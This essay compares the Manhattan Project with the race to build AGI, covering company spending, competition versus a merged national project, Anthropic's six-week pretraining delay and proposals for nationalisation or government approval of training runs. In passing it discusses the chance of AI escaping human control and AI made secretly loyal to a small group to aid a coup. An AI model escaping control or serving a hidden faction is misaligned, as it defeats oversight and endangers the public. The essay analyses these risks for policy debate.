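The Manhattan Project achieved more because so little was being spent on the bomb when it began. If American companies already spend $300 billion a year on AI, a hundredfold increase like the bomb's would cost $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the US economy. No government can repeat the 1942 increase in spending for AI, because private investors have already made most of it.

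The case is weaker for ideas. A state programme would recruit largely from the same few thousand researchers, and competing companies already try different approaches in parallel. A merged project might try fewer, and could settle on one design too soon, as the centrifuge teams did. But if AI models can do the research themselves, more computing power would produce more ideas, which would make the next models better at research. Anyone who expects this has good reason to think money could bring AGI forward by more than 17 months.

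Money can help with safety too, by paying for more researchers, tests and monitors. But there is no list of safety methods known to include one that works, so trying many in parallel doesn't guarantee success. Ord also warns against leaving safety until a project has almost reached general intelligence. Soviet spies obtained key ideas about the bomb within roughly two months to two years, and he expects AI projects to leak about as fast. The leading project would then have almost no time to spare for safety, so he argues that safety work has to happen alongside the rest of the project.

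A sponsor can probably get the most capable system somewhat sooner by spending more. If it also needs to rely on the system, it must wait for the safety research, and building data centres faster will not speed up that research unless the models can do it too.

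## One state sponsor then, several companies now

A crash programme also needs somebody in charge. The US government paid for the Manhattan Project, gathered the scientists and kept the work secret. Several companies are now trying to build AGI, each with its own investors, staff and secrets, and none can give the others orders. Critics of the analogy say this makes the Manhattan Project a poor guide to how AGI will come about.

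The contrast between one state sponsor and several companies is slightly overstated. Five countries worked on a bomb during the war, so the world never had a single sponsor. Private companies also did much of the American work. DuPont built and ran the Hanford plant under contract, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government decided what DuPont would build and owned the result, and nobody has that position in AI.

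### What the war brought together

Martin and Halina partly attribute the speed of the Manhattan Project to an unusual concentration of talent, money and urgency. During the 1930s many of the people who had created modern physics left Central Europe, and many of them took posts at American universities. When the United States entered the war, it could set a large share of the best-qualified people to work on one weapon, although Ord notes that radar and other wartime projects needed scientists too. AI's experts are far more scattered, and they work for companies that have to make a profit. Martin and Halina suspect that many people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI would be appalled if a government took experts from their jobs and shut them away in a remote laboratory.

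Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 that only a wealthy state with a single purpose could pay for a project like the bomb, and probably only in wartime. Their example was the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993, when its cost had reached $12 billion. That was about $1.4 billion in wartime dollars, less than the bomb had cost.

The Manhattan Project's urgency came from fear of Hitler, and Martin and Halina doubted that any worry about AI could match it. Their doubt was reasonable in 2019 but is harder to defend now. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI might soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. Fear of Hitler made the physicists hurry, but these employees want governments to develop ways to slow AI down.

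A state sponsor did not guarantee secrecy either. When the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his first visit to the Soviet project's laboratory in Moscow, he asked some children for directions, and one pointed him to the place "where they're making the atomic bomb". Ord suggests that the Soviets were careless because they were behind and thought they had little to lose from spies. If he is right, AI companies that are behind may also guard their work less carefully than the leader does.

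### Private capital and chief executives

The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* column, that the real difference between the Manhattan Project and AI is who pays. He describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy that opened an era of government-funded research at large universities. AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms, while research budgets were moving from the public to the private sector. Technology companies first paid for it from their own large cash reserves, but the race to AGI has since made them dependent on Wall Street.

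Oppenheimer had no financial stake in the bomb, but Tooze adds that the leading figures are now businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks and asked for rules to control the pace of AI, people immediately suspected them of trying to protect their market position.

The companies' accounts support Tooze's point about money. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the cash left after paying for their investments. Over the latest 12 months it came to $62 billion, 70 per cent less than a year earlier, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative for all of them except Microsoft. If that continues, they will have to use up savings or raise outside money. The date of AGI may therefore depend on how long investors will wait for a return. Roosevelt did not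 need the bomb to make money, so a stock-market crash in 1944 would have mattered much less to Los Alamos than one now would to an AI company.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) is more concerned with who decides. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone. Gibbons argues that chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have similar power, since each can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people, though more slowly and through people who misuse it. She thinks the nuclear comparison is useful as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

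Chief executives are not quite as free as a president in this respect. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. A company's board can also intervene, though when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he returned within a week.

A president who decides against a nuclear launch settles the matter for the whole country, while a chief executive who decides against building a dangerous model settles it for only one company. This difference matters more for a timeline, because a competitor may build something similar a few months later.

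### How the spending compares

The American bomb cost about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, or roughly $40 billion in today's money, and spending peaked in 1944 at 0.4 per cent of GDP. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

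The table compares Fitzgerald's figures for each company with figures for the bomb. It uses a US GDP of $30.5 trillion, the figure implied by a 2025 estimate from the research group Epoch AI. The economy has grown since, so the shares of GDP for 2026 are slightly too high.

| | Spending in one year | Share of US GDP | Compared with the bomb's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bomb programme, 1944 | About $20 billion in today's money | 0.4% | Half |
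| Meta, 2026 | $135–145 billion | 0.5% | 3.5 times |
| Microsoft, 2026 | $170 billion | 0.6% | 4 times |
| Google, 2026 | $195–205 billion | 0.7% | 5 times |
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7% | 5.5 times |
| All four, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.4% | 18 times |

In the third quarter, the four companies together spent the whole cost of the bomb about every two and a half weeks. The bomb cost as much as nine days of American war spending. Fitzgerald thinks the companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

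These totals exaggerate how much money is going into AGI. Only about $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter was for its cloud-computing business. The data centres also run search engines, advertising and chatbots for existing customers, and some of them are outside the United States. But the totals leave out researchers' salaries and every other company's spending. If only a tenth of the money, about $73 billion, went towards building more capable models, that would still be more than the bomb's total cost, but it would be 0.24 per cent of GDP, well below the bomb's peak share in 1944.

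In 2019 Martin and Halina wrote that no AI project was "near Manhattan-like numbers", and that worldwide investment in AI might reach that scale over several decades. Investment reached it in less than seven years, in peacetime and mostly without government money, so this part of their argument is out of date. Their point that the bomb's money all went to one well-coordinated project is stronger. The four companies in the table compete with one another, and much of what they build serves customers who have no interest in AGI.

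### What a national project could train

A government could try to supply the missing coordination. Berg and Ho (2025) calculated in two ways how much computation a national project could put into one model, in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI.

First, they assumed that the United States would spend 0.8 per cent of GDP a year, or about $244 billion, which is the share it spent on NASA at the height of the Apollo programme. Three years of such spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. Second, they counted the AI chips that American companies were already likely to own by the end of 2027, equivalent to 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Pooled for 100 days, those could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

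Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4 and about 500 times as much as any company had used by mid-2025. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, so Berg and Ho expected chips to run short before electricity did.

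By 2026 the four companies were investing about three times as much as this hypothetical project would, so it would mainly serve to put the chips under one management. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the chips alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computation and bring its growth forward by about a year.

Even that may be optimistic. Engineers have to work up to a very large training run through a series of smaller ones, which takes time however many chips they have. A war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for a national project, could also cut off the supply of chips. And Berg and Ho estimated how soon a project could train a huge model, but that model might still fall short of AGI.

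### How several sponsors change the date

Rival companies keep their results from one another, so they waste effort repeating the same discoveries and mistakes. Groves also paid for rival methods, but he could combine them, as he did with the uranium plants, whereas Google is unlikely to give OpenAI a partly trained model to finish.

However, several sponsors will probably try more approaches than one would, and AGI arrives when the first of them succeeds. Suppose that each of four companies is equally likely to succeed at any time in the next ten years, independently of the others. Each company would take five years on average, but the first success would come after an average of two. If the companies merged and followed one design, the merged project would have to work two and a half times as fast as a single company to match that.

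Real AI companies are not independent, because they use similar methods, hire one another's staff and study one another's products. If all four would succeed or fail together, competition would save no time, and even a small gain from merging would bring AGI sooner. Real companies probably fall somewhere between full independence and that extreme, so it isn't obvious that a merger would speed things up.

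Having several sponsors also makes the work much harder to stop. In 1944 Roosevelt could have ended the American project with an order, and the world would probably have waited years for a bomb. When several companies are close together, a pause by the leader delays the first AGI by no more than its lead, so a company three months ahead would delay it by about three months even if it quit altogether.

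Amodei has written that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, even if every American company stopped, AGI would come at most about a year later. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers rely on learning from American models.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

One company has tried slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had publicly opposed the idea two days before.

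Amodei followed this in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to make its models better aligned and harder to steal. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race.

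In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of a pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The delay is so short mainly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the researchers will have six more weeks of ideas to use when pretraining begins. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence about the effects of competition than it may seem, because even a company with no rivals would gain little time by postponing one training run while continuing its other work.

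Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying this with a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same AI Futures Project model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because every new model has to wait. It is still far less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

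These results come from one model of a process that nobody has yet seen, and they could be badly wrong. Lifland draws a stronger conclusion than Amodei. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would need an international agreement. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also asked the US government to support an international effort, because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

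### Should the state take over?

A single national project would at least have a director who could order a pause. Some people also favour such a project for security. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's best guess in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good. They are very unsure, but they think anyone confident that a merger is a good idea should be less confident.

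They accept that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies. But they think regulation could also reduce it somewhat, and that competition has benefits, because rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. The effect on the race with China could be good or bad. A longer American lead would leave more time to be careful near the end, but bureaucracy might use up the lead, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause. A single project would be easier to protect from theft, but it would also be a more attractive target.

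Hadshar and Davidson base their conclusion mainly on the danger of concentrated power. With only one project, few outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, or to notice that somebody had made the AI secretly loyal to a small group. They think this would make a coup more likely. Ordinary people would also have worse AI, because a monopoly has less reason to sell its best models. Congress could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring those rules.

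Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that AI has a less than 10 per cent chance of escaping human control. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater might accept more concentrated power in return for the ability to stop development. Their conclusion also depends on governments being able to restrain several competing companies. The employees say in their statement that the tools to do this do not yet exist, which makes the case against a merger somewhat weaker than it looked in 2024.

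In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to seize the AI companies without paying their owners. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few rich men who have proved untrustworthy. He cites a bill that Anthropic drafted, which he reports would let regulators block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a model doesn't make smaller harms legal, but he has reason to ask why the threshold is so high.

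Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, so confiscation without payment would face an obvious legal challenge. His plan also has a political difficulty, because he objects that AI is becoming part of the "Security State", but nationalisation would give that state direct control of it.

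Adam Thierer opposes every form of nationalisation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that in a market, firms find out which ideas work by trying them, whereas officials running AI would have to choose the firms and technical methods themselves. This argument is strong when nobody knows the best route, but it is much weaker against people who want a state takeover in order to slow AI down, because some of them would see the slower innovation he predicts as a benefit.

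### Influence without ownership

Thierer also rejects "soft" nationalisation, in which the government takes shares in AI companies or part of their profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. According to reports that the R Street Institute cites, senior officials in the Trump administration have held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. Owning shares might not slow the companies down, because a government that earns money when they grow has one more reason to let them grow quickly.

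The government can also influence companies as their customer or regulator. It already buys their systems for military use, and it could make good security a condition of its contracts. The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force add research funding and policy coordination but do not put anyone in command of the companies.

Forethought describes two arrangements between a merger and open competition. In one, a central project does only the pretraining and safety testing, then shares models almost as good as its best with private companies, which adapt and sell them. In the other, the companies stay separate but need a central body's approval before they train a much more capable model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features meant to make a fully centralised project less dangerous if a government chooses one anyway.

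Amodei has proposed something close to the approval system. He wants the government to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland agrees, though he expects bitter disputes over individual cases because the science of measuring these risks is so immature. With this power, a president could stop American work on AGI, as Roosevelt could have stopped work on the bomb, but developers in other countries could continue.
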